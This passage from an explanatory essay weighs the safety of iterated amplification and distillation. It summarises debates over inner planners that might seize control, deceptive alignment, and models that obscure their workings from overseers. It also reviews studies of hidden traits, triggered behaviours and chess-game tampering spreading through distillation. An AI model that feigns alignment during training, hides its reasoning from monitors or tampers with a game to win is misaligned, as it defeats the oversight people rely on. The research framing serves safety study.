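In the calculation above, the greatest benefit would come from people noticing bad subanswers, which would lower $s$. Reducing $s$ from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3 cuts the share of wrong answers after twenty generations from 73% to 1.9%. A transit planner can probably spot a bridge cost that is a tenth of what it should be, but is less likely to notice one that is 3% too low, or a flawed forecast built on a method that only the assistants understand.

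People could also rework a sample of questions to measure how far the model had drifted. With 500 questions, they would expect about five departures if the true rate were 1%, and would have a 61% chance of finding none if it were 0.1%. A sample this size is enough to catch the fast growth in the table's last row before the drift becomes large, but only on questions that people can still answer with help they have reason to trust. For the hardest questions in a late generation, the only help comes from the models whose drift they are trying to measure.

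## What a faithful-looking copy may carry inside

Reworking a sample of questions shows how far a model's answers have drifted, but not how the model reached them. Two models can use different methods to reach the same answers on the whole sample, then give different answers to the next question. Distillation allows this because it trains a model to match only the answers. Christiano and colleagues expected their model to stop dividing questions the way the person did, and thought it might solve tasks "in a totally different way".

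In the permutation example, H found the fifth power by halving the exponent. A model could instead use the fact that all eight numbers lie on one loop, 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 and back to 1, and count five places along it. That shortcut is harmless, but a shortcut in a transit report may not be. If the overseer has nearly always preferred the design with more stations, a model could learn to recommend that design regardless of anything else. Its reports would match the overseer's until a city proposed a design with many badly placed stations.

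A more serious worry is that the model's method might include a goal of its own. David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that human decisions come from planning, so a model that imitates them well should end up with something close to a planning process. Alignment researchers use the term mesa-optimiser, or more plainly inner planner, for a learned process that searches for ways to reach a goal. The copying formula scores such a planner's answers regardless of its goal.

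### The case that a good imitator is safe

Cohen and Hutter, writing in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, think that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control, so an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person. Imitation learning pushes a model towards being indistinguishable from people, which they consider a safe target, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to defend every step of the argument.

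Cohen and Hutter rebut six such arguments, most of which describe how one part of an imitator could take over the rest. One, based on Krueger's post, is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" describes some human actions more simply than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler description and act on it. They reply that the imitator has to account for all its data, and even very thorough human work looks nothing like a plan that begins by taking over the world to ensure success. A description in which people plan like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would also be more complicated.

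### An inner planner that directs attention

Yudkowsky made another of the six arguments in 2008. In Cohen and Hutter's version, it has five steps:

1. To imitate people, a model has to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires choices about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Some part of the model must make these choices with the goal of an accurate prediction.
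4. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. That part of the model will recognise this and try to take control.

For example, a model that predicts a transit planner's report might have to choose whether to use its limited computation to examine the budget or the planner's habits. With more computers, it could examine both.

Cohen and Hutter first note that predicting one action is a very short-term goal, while taking control makes most sense for long-term ones. Their main reply compares two models that the inner planner could hold of what its choices affect. Model N covers only the calculation that produces the prediction. In this model, attending to the budget changes the later steps of the calculation, and the effects end once the prediction comes out. Model M adds that the calculation runs on a physical computer on Earth, through which the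 planner's choices might affect the outside world.

Both models fit the planner's experience equally well, because its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation before it finished. Engineers build computers so that running a program doesn't disturb the surroundings. A strange enough calculation might still affect the hardware in some unintended way, but a planner that had never seen this happen would have no reason to try it. Since Model N is much simpler, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to act on it and never treat the outside world as something it can change.

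Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity even if a good imitator already knows a lot about Earth, including its computers. Knowing what a computer does isn't enough to know what would follow if it did something else. To compare its options, the planner also needs a rule for inserting each possible choice into its picture of that computer, and the laws of physics don't supply this rule.

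### An inner planner that waits

Deceptive alignment is a more patient version of the same danger. Hubinger and co-authors described it in 2019, and applied to imitation it works like this:

1. Training produces a model that contains an inner planner with a goal of its own.
2. The planner understands that it is in training, and that answers unlike the person's lead to changes in its parameters.
3. It gives the person's answers so that training leaves its goal alone.
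4. Once people put the model to use, it pursues that goal.

An honest imitator and a deceptive one could give identical answers in training, so the training objective would score them equally. Collecting more answers at random wouldn't tell them apart if the deceptive one misbehaves only in rare situations, as with the rare bad messages in Yudkowsky's calculation. This problem is separate from whether HCH is a good target, because the deceptive model isn't optimizing for HCH.

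Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper took its examples from reward-trained agents, though Hubinger maintains that the argument covers any kind of training. Cohen and Hutter also dispute the beliefs in the second step. A planner inside an imitator is useful only because it helps predict people, and it can do that without believing that its world continues after the next change to the model's parameters. It also doesn't need to regard the changed model as its future self and care what that model does.

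Cohen and Hutter also reply that the planner couldn't protect itself from training. A deceptive model must contain one part that predicts what the person would do and another, the planner, that decides whether to output that prediction. During training the planner always approves the prediction, so they argue that training should replace it with a fixed "yes" or use its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't steer this process, because its only real choice is whether to approve the prediction, while each round of training adjusts a great many parameters.

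The two parts might share parameters, which complicates the reply. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, its ability to recognise artists fades as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They expect unused scheming to fade in the same way, but say that this argument isn't conclusive and that the outcome depends on how the network is built. They don't estimate how quickly the scheming would fade. An idle planner that barely reduces the model's accuracy might last through a long training run.

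### Two objections

One critic agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought the main argument for this was weak. Nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do with that much power. The critic expected that at least one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could get it and keep it. A defender of the paper replied that people usually gain power gradually and care less about each further gain, and that a good imitator would do the same. The critic thought imitators were safe mainly because they wouldn't be powerful enough to do much harm. That reason doesn't apply to iterated amplification, which is meant to make imitators more powerful.

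Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a deeper objection. Cohen and Hutter's replies assume that honest imitation is the simplest explanation of the data, and she argues that it may not be. An exact description of a human brain is very long, so a learner that favors short descriptions gives an exact model of one a low starting probability. But the brain's features have causes, such as its evolutionary history, and a system that modeled those causes could work out many facts about people without storing them.

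Simulating the whole world, including its brains, would take too much computation and would need extra text to specify which part of the world to predict. Kosoy therefore suspects that the best available explanation might be an agent that reasons better than the learning algorithm and predicts people for its own purposes. She doesn't expect it to be a passive predictor, because in her theory reasoning that well can't be fully separated from pursuing goals.

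Cohen and Hutter answer a related argument of Christiano's by saying that such an agent would also have to single out the right person to predict, so it doesn't avoid that part of the description. Their answer doesn't settle Kosoy's point about the brain. Others in the discussion with Kosoy noted that language models seem to plan because they imitate people who plan, not the other way round. It is much easier to get planning from them by asking them to imitate it than by making a prediction depend on a hard problem. Kosoy found it plausible that the models of the time had not reached the stage that worried her. She expected an imitator to reach that stage before it could infer facts about human brains from its knowledge of the wider world, but she couldn't turn this into a measurable milestone.

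### When the target is a group

Cohen and Hutter's paper is about imitating people, but in iterated amplification only the first generation imitates people alone. Later generations imitate a person working with models, each of which stands in for an earlier group, so some of the replies are no longer supported.

The main argument compares what the imitator does with what people have done. But nobody has seen what a thousand copies of one transit planner would do together, so the fact that no person has ever given a particular answer is weak evidence that the answer is a poor imitation. Cohen and Hutter's reply to another of the six arguments has the same weakness. In that argument, an imitator comes to treat its own actions as part of a story about an AI that takes over the world. They reply that the story wouldn't contain a plan that works, because no human author could write one. But if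 amplification succeeds, the imitated group may be able to write one.

The reply about attention also assumes that a planner inside the model never sees its choices affect anything beyond the current calculation. But in the 2018 algorithm, X's answers to subquestions help determine the answers on which X later trains. A planner that noticed this would have some evidence that its choices have effects beyond one prediction. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes a possible result in which a model gives simpler and less useful answers so that the person who relies on them becomes easier to predict. For example, if every assistant reported only a round figure, the final transit report would be easier to copy. The copying formula doesn't reward this directly, because it scores each answer against a target that is already fixed.

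The argument that training gradually removes an idle planner depends much less than the others on who is being imitated, so it holds up better when amplification and distillation are repeated. But a new inner planner could also form in each generation, and a faulty model helps to train its successor.

### Hubinger's checks during training

Even defenders of imitative amplification don't claim that behaving like a trusted person makes a model safe to amplify. In *An overview of 11 proposals*, Hubinger suggests ruling out deception by checking for a simpler property, which he calls myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences, so it has no reason to behave well now to gain something later.

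Developers would need a way to see inside a network and confirm that it chooses answers myopically. Myopia also can't correct flaws in the group being imitated. If the group would deceive someone in a certain situation, a perfect myopic copy would too.

Hubinger describes two ways to apply such a check. In intermittent oversight, the amplified overseer inspects the model whenever training moves on to a new target. The overseer uses transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, and searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. Inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins, since an already deceptive model might hide the evidence.

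The overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model has copied, which should help it inspect the model. But the model may become stronger than those targets if it finds a compact way to do what they did, and Hubinger thinks the method needs such compression to be practical. The shortcuts that make distillation worthwhile could therefore also make the model harder to inspect. Even an overseer stronger than the model could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find.

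Relaxed adversarial training makes the check part of the objective. The model learns to copy the amplified overseer and, at the same time, to lower the overseer's estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. In the notation used earlier, developers could minimise

$$L(M') = -J_{\text{copy}}(M') + \lambda\,C(M')$$

where $C(M')$ is that estimate and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The aim is to push the model away from deception throughout training, before any deception has formed. For this to work, some model must be able both to imitate HCH and to convince the overseer that it is safe. The overseer also has to do more work than in occasional inspections.

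The main risk is that a model trained on the check could learn to pass it by making its workings too obscure for the overseer to find anything wrong. Hubinger considers this danger greater in approval-based amplification, which already gives the model an incentive to fool the person. All these proposals rely on transparency tools good enough to detect the property being checked, and the 2020 paper leaves open whether developers will have them.

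### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a hidden trait without planning to. In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second copy came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, the one developers adapt by further training, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

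Cloud and co-authors also proved a result that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by $\Delta$, which includes the change that made it like owls. Let $J$ record how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly, on whatever inputs the training data contain. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$. If a student starts from the base and takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by

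$$s = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if every input is a list of numbers. This guarantee doesn't cover a student whose starting parameters differ from the teacher's.

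Later experiments showed that students can also pick up skills and conditional behaviours. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday requests. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student learned only from number sequences, including the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student answered in French on 23.5% of requests with women's names and on none with men's names.

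In a third test, the teacher tended to cheat at a chess task it could win only by tampering with the game. Its student, again trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues chose such traits because they resemble misaligned behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The French example is especially relevant because the student acquired a hidden rule from data that contained neither the trigger nor the response. But the students always fell short of their teachers, and the transfer depended heavily on the training method.

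### Is a shared base necessary?

Evidence on this has shifted. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. After learning from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, the Qwen student named them 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran far more combinations of small models and found some transfer in every condition. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, then measured the gain among those students:

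| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia model | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A developer could therefore weaken this channel, but not close it, by using a different base model for each generation. The benefit also depends on how the student learns. With on-policy distillation, the remedy for compounding mistakes discussed earlier, Tang and colleagues found no consistent difference between teacher-student pairs that shared a base model and pairs that didn't.

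Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used the same method with teachers they had trained to give harmful advice or other misaligned responses. The prompts were harmless and the students never trained on text the teachers had written, but the students still picked up the misalignment. This method passed on more of it than ordinary training on the teachers' answers did.

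The same problem can arise when a judge scores answers instead of writing them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained students on a judge's scores and tested traits such as rudeness and harshness. In nine of twelve combinations, the student's preferences began to shift in a direction the researchers could predict before training, but its behaviour shifted that way in only four.

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link it to LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them,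 compared with 8.9% for the original model. Tang and colleagues later found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer comes from the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different words or numbers. Leaving those positions out of training prevents most of the transfer. But developers can only find them if they know which traits to compare, and the worry in a long loop is about traits nobody has thought of.

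### Ten generations from one base

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran the closest test of repeated copying. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the filtered numbers and repeated this for ten generations, in three separate chains. When asked about animals, the first model named owls in all its answers. The copies named owls in 55.6% of answers after one generation and 21.1% after ten, while the untouched base model never named them in 300 answers.

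The trait also remained where behaviour gave no sign of it. Without the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models never named owls, so a check of behaviour alone in that setting would have missed the trait in all of them. But Vo and colleagues found that the models' internal activity had still shifted from the base in the same direction as that of the original owl-loving models. When they added the difference between a tenth-generation model's activity and the base's to the base's own activity, the base named owls in about 19% of answers, again without the standing instructions.

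The experiment covers one harmless trait in one model. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates don't describe a typical teacher. They couldn't tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or level off.

Reassuringly, the trait faded in every chain, and other work suggests that restarting from the base model helps. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on text from their predecessors, this time with the trait visible in the text. When each round restarted from the base model, traits such as sycophancy or misalignment mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments that trained on documents, they grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

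Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers over the original model's. This training is closer to approval-based amplification than to copying. But the 2018 algorithm also keeps training a single model without restarting, and that choice may affect the model's traits as well as training efficiency.

None of these chains included amplification or a person. In iterated amplification, having a person write the final answers might interrupt the transfer, because the person doesn't share a base model with the student. The interruption would be weaker if H′, the model that stands in for the person, came from the same base model as X. Developers could test this by giving an early X a harmless trait, such as a love of owls, and comparing how much of it survives when a person writes the answers with how much survives when H′ does.

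A shared base can also preserve good traits. The mathematics above applies equally to restraint that nobody thought to test for, and Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could restore a misaligned model's alignment. But the new model is pulled towards the previous model, including anything that model acquired by accident, rather than towards the people it was meant to imitate.

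## Learning on the job, and keeping pace with systems trained on reward

A distilled model that faithfully copies a transit planner could still fall behind her within a year. She would keep learning, for example about battery buses or a new signalling system, while the copy would know only what it knew when its training ended. Steven Byrnes raised this problem in 2025 in reply to Wyeth and Demski's adviser protocol, and it also applies to iterated amplification.

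### A copy of a person at one moment

Byrnes accepted that imitation might capture a snapshot of a person, but doubted that it could capture how the person works things out over weeks and months. He argued that language models trained only to predict text are strong in subjects that people already understand, but their parameters stop changing when training ends. They can still learn from the text in their context, but he considers this a poor substitute. He concluded that the first distillation would be a "giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

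Developers could restore the lost capability by adding a separate process that keeps training the model while people use it. But Cohen and Hutter's argument that the model is probably safe would then no longer apply, because it covers only imitation learners. Byrnes gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are always nice to the ghosts. If the program then improves through training that rewards a higher score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

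Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. He wanted a system trained only by imitation, with better algorithms that would keep it faithful to the person over long periods and let it learn as the person would. He granted that current methods couldn't do this. But he expected the obstacles to be similar to those that keep any language model from learning continually, and saw no reason why imitation should lag far behind.

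Byrnes thought the reason was that other methods don't need anyone to copy. If no human had ever played Go, imitation would be useless for building a Go program, but AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, would learn just as well.

### From Elo 2500 to 3500

To make the disagreement precise, Byrnes proposed a test with chess:

1. Train AlphaZero by self-play until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop.
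2. Collect records of its play at every stage from 0 to 2500.
3. Train an ordinary neural network, such as a transformer, to imitate this whole history of improvement.
4. Freeze the network's parameters and have it continue the history, with no further training and no self-play.

AlphaZero could reach an Elo rating of 3500 by continuing to train, but Byrnes felt sure that the frozen network could not. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 3500 would take about 99.7% of the points against one rated 2500. Byrnes thought a person's progress from confusion to expertise in a new field was the same kind of process as AlphaZero's continued training.

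The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that a language model could do what AlphaZero does by writing it out as text. In his Go example, the model would list 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, giving 196 positions, about as many as fit in a large context. It would estimate the value of each position, use those estimates to correct its evaluation of the original position, and then train on the correction. Byrnes didn't dispute that this could work. But gwern's version changes the model's parameters, so it is another way of adding a learning process, which the test rules out.

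Wyeth first agreed that the frozen network would fail. When Byrnes explained that he also meant future imitation learners, Wyeth said those would succeed if they had access to the game and could play about as many games as AlphaZero does, even without using AlphaZero's search and training procedure.

Much of the remaining disagreement was over what counts as imitation. Wyeth counted a system as an imitator even if it updated its parameters while in use, as long as it had learned how to do so by imitating a learner. Byrnes described this as searching a family of learning algorithms for the one that matches a particular person. He accepted that this would work in principle if developers already had a family that included human learning. Nobody has one, and Wyeth agreed that his version must start from a very good continual learning algorithm.

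### Textbooks, notes and frozen parameters

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the learner's own algorithm and run it. But a trained transformer's parameters are fixed, so it would have to reproduce, in its temporary internal activity, what another system achieves by changing its parameters over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they will be after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning that leads from one to the other.

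Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra. Suppose developers remove the subject entirely from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on it into the model's context. Each sentence connects ideas that are new to the model, such as matrices and eigenvectors. A human student's brain would change over weeks of study until the sentences made sense. The model has to interpret the books again for each word it writes, using a fixed number of layers of computation. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks.

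One reader replied that the model could write notes to itself, carrying the result of one pass through its layers into the next. The fixed number of layers would then no longer limit how many steps of reasoning could build on each other. The model might also learn to write explanations that suit it unusually well. Byrnes answered that notes are just more textbook, which the model must again make sense of in a single pass. The reader agreed that current models would fail the test but still thought that larger ones might pass. But the reader expected models to learn this use of notes from reward training, so the reply doesn't clearly apply to a pure imitator.

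Another reader pointed out that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have seemed to rule out models that work on an unfamiliar program for eight hours. Byrnes doesn't count such work as learning. He argues that someone who had read code day and night for a century could do it by recombining what they already knew. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim harder to test, because a model's success on any task can be attributed to the huge amount of text it was trained on.

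A smaller version of the chess test is practical. Researchers could record a reward-trained program while it is still improving, cut the record off early, and see whether an imitator trained on it goes on to beat every score in the record. One reader thought an existing experiment had already shown an imitator doing this, but later conceded that the graph didn't show whether the imitator had exceeded the best play it was trained on.

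### Whether the loop can do the learning

Iterated amplification changes a model's parameters only between generations. A tree of imitators could work out something new and write it down, and the next model would learn it in training. Wyeth leaned towards thinking that something like this, with occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning, would be enough for continual learning. The objective would also stay purely imitative, since each successor would learn to copy what a person and their assistants had written.

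Byrnes doubts that it would work, because he thinks a closed system of language models can't invent useful new concepts and then build them into its own parameters by training on its own output. A reader offered a recent mathematics system as a counterexample. He answered that the system relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to identify correct proofs. Most questions about public transport can't be checked automatically in this way.

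The main question is whether copies with frozen parameters can understand a new idea well enough to write something worth training on. This resembles Yudkowsky's problem about people who each live for one day. If a group of copies could work out even the first chapter of linear algebra, the next generation would start with that chapter in its parameters and need to work out only the second. If the copies can't do this, the real person in the overseer could study the subject for a month and then demonstrate it, but the loop would learn new subjects only as fast as people do.

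Learning during use also makes a system harder to evaluate. Byrnes noted that a test of an AI's cybersecurity skills shows little about what it could do after a long period of study. A loop that learns only between generations partly avoids this problem, because developers can examine each new model before using it.

### How much slowdown is acceptable

A method that is safer but much slower may never be used. In his 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that a scheme a million times slower than its rivals would be unacceptable, and said that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky set a looser limit of around twentyfold. Both were thinking of a race that less careful developers would win.

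Hubinger is more relaxed. He would put safety first, and thinks that even in a race it is probably fine to accept a cost that is only a constant factor. He also gives three reasons to expect imitative amplification to keep up:

- It is a form of language modelling, so it benefits from general progress in language modelling.
- Language, including any images and videos embedded in it, is probably rich enough for the first important uses of advanced AI, such as helping to design a better AI. Fine motor control might need something else, but he doesn't expect it to be essential.
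- Developers can concentrate training on the questions that matter most, either by choosing which ones to train on or by giving them more weight.

The third point answers the complaint that imitation treats all data alike. With a positive weight $w(Q)$ for each question, the copying formula becomes

$$J_w(M') = \mathbb{E}_{Q\sim D}\left[w(Q)\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim \mathrm{Amp}(M)(Q)}\left[\log M'(A\mid Q)\right]\right]$$

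A perfect copy still gets the best possible score, because it does best on every question. A model too small to copy everything would make more of its mistakes on questions with low weights. For example, it might copy the safety analysis closely and the introduction loosely.

The first reason has weakened since Hubinger gave it in 2020. Better text prediction still helps an imitator, but a developer who refuses to use reward training can't benefit from the progress that comes from it.

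### Running a faithful copy faster

Byrnes also asked why anyone with a faithful imitation of a person that can learn would need a complicated scheme. They could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work together on making AI safe. The copies would do 100 million days of work every day, and each would live through 1,000 years in ten calendar years.

Wyeth replied that a copy might not stay faithful for 1,000 years. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. Short runs on many problems in parallel avoid this and would be powerful, but he expected them to be much less capable than systems that are easier to build. He also thought that developers would eventually want to go beyond human ability in kind as well as in speed.

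The first answer also applies to anchoring. If nobody can say what a planner would conclude after several centuries, we can't compare the copy's conclusion with the planner's. Iterated amplification avoids running any copy for that long by giving each one a short task and relying on the group to compensate for what no single copy has time to learn. It is therefore most useful when copies are faithful for a day but not for decades. If copies stayed faithful and kept learning for decades, running them faster would probably achieve most of what developers want from iterated amplification, without repeated distillation.

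### How developers combine imitation and reward

Most current training begins with imitation and ends with reward. A typical sequence is:

1. **Pretraining:** the model learns to predict a very large collection of text.
2. **Mid-training:** it continues to predict text, but from a smaller and better collection, often rich in mathematics, science or code.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning:** it copies chosen examples of good answers.
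4. **Reward training:** it attempts tasks and learns from a score.

An open recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) follows this order. Developers also use distillation, usually to give a smaller model the skills of a stronger one trained on reward.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the fourth stage became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so developers don't need a learned model of human approval. These checks provide an external signal of success, as the result of a game of Go does, and the amplification loop was designed to work without one.

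Imitation still accounts for much of the improvement. In *PRISM*'s (2026) experiments on open models, mid-training raised the average score on six tests by 14 to 18 points, and reward training added another 8 to 12. Overall, the averages rose from less than 12 to between 29 and 42. Without mid-training, reward training was much less effective, and most models still scored near zero on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

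An imitative approach would have to match very capable systems. As of late 2026, the best models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers trained them on reward as well as by imitation, so their results don't show how far imitation alone could go.

### Does reward training add abilities or bring them out?

If reward training only makes an imitative model use what it already knows, a purely imitative path gives up less than it seems to. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

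$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts therefore has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

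Reward training has made this model far more reliable, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, the starting version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but steadily fell with 256 attempts.

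Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the reward-trained model could. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, however, improved a smaller model no matter how many attempts it was allowed. This shows that copying can pass on new skills, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained on reward, so it doesn't show that imitation alone can produce them.

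Later experiments partly support this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test of a 14-billion-parameter model in which reward training raised scores by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem and by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 attempts. With 64 attempts, however, the original model solved more problems than the reward-trained one.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the words responsible for a small model's gain from reward training, which had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write each answer but used the reward-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

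The mixture also kept more variety than the reward-trained model, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4%. But making the original model's preferred answers more likely gave no consistent improvement on AIME, and neither did inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules. The few changed choices seem to be ones the original model wouldn't reliably have made. An overseer who could supply them might get much of the benefit without reward training, but in this experiment they came from a reward-trained model.

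### When reward training does add something

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the conflicting results come from differences in problem difficulty. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reward training at any difficulty improved pass@1 on the problems covered in pretraining, but never pass@128. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42%.

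The models could also transfer their skills to a new setting, such as a story about a school instead of a zoo, but only if pretraining had included a little of that setting. Reward training carried the skills over when the new setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

Other researchers disagree about whether reward training can teach a model to combine skills that it has only used separately:

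- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had copied some two-part problems learned from reward to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the same individual skills but had seen no combinations didn't improve at all.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with ordinary reward training, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%.
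- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on reward handled more numbers than they had practised with and found solutions with unfamiliar structures.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often mastered two mathematical skills separately but failed in almost every case that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

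Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. The effect of reward training depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each part. In experiments with three small models, some had mastered every part but didn't improve because they never produced a full solution during training. After a modest number of examples showing how to combine the parts, reward training produced large gains. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) similarly reports that reward training can expand what an early version of a model can do, but does so reliably only if the model already has enough latent ability.

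### What a purely imitative path would have to replace

The three situations that Qu distinguishes suggest different substitutes for reward training:

| What the imitative model can do | What reward training adds | What amplification could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| It sometimes solves the whole problem | Much more frequent success | The overseer picks the best of several attempts, and the next model copies it |
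| It can do every part but rarely combines them | New combinations, if it sometimes succeeds or has seen examples | A person divides the problem, and copies of the model solve the parts |
| It can't do some of the parts | Little, until the model learns them another way | New human demonstrations, or a discovery by the group |

In the first situation, the imitator's main disadvantage is that it needs more attempts. If it succeeds once in 50 attempts, it needs 35 to have an even chance of at least one success, while a reward-trained model that succeeds half the time needs only one. Using 35 times as much computation every time would be well beyond Christiano's limit. With distillation, much of the extra computation only has to be done once, since the next model learns to give the chosen answer directly. But somebody has to recognise the right attempt, and an overseer who searches for the best-rated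 answer brings back many of the risks of reward training.

Amplification looks most competitive in the second situation. Reward training stalls when a model never finds a complete solution, but with amplification the model doesn't need to find one alone if a person can divide the problem. The 2018 experiments needed only thousands of demonstrations of how to divide a problem. The work of producing training answers also looks manageable. Those experiments used three to ten calls to each model per question, while Yue and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question in their own reward training. This is only a rough comparison, because calls vary in length and people's time is expensive.

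Byrnes's objection matters most in the third situation. Reward training doesn't easily supply missing skills to a model either. But systems trained this way can practise on millions of tasks that a program can check, and some of their successes may lead to methods that no person has demonstrated. *PRISM* reports that reward training gradually solved some problems on which a model had at first failed completely. A developer relying on imitation would need the group of copies to make such discoveries through its own reasoning, and to recognise them without a program to check the results.
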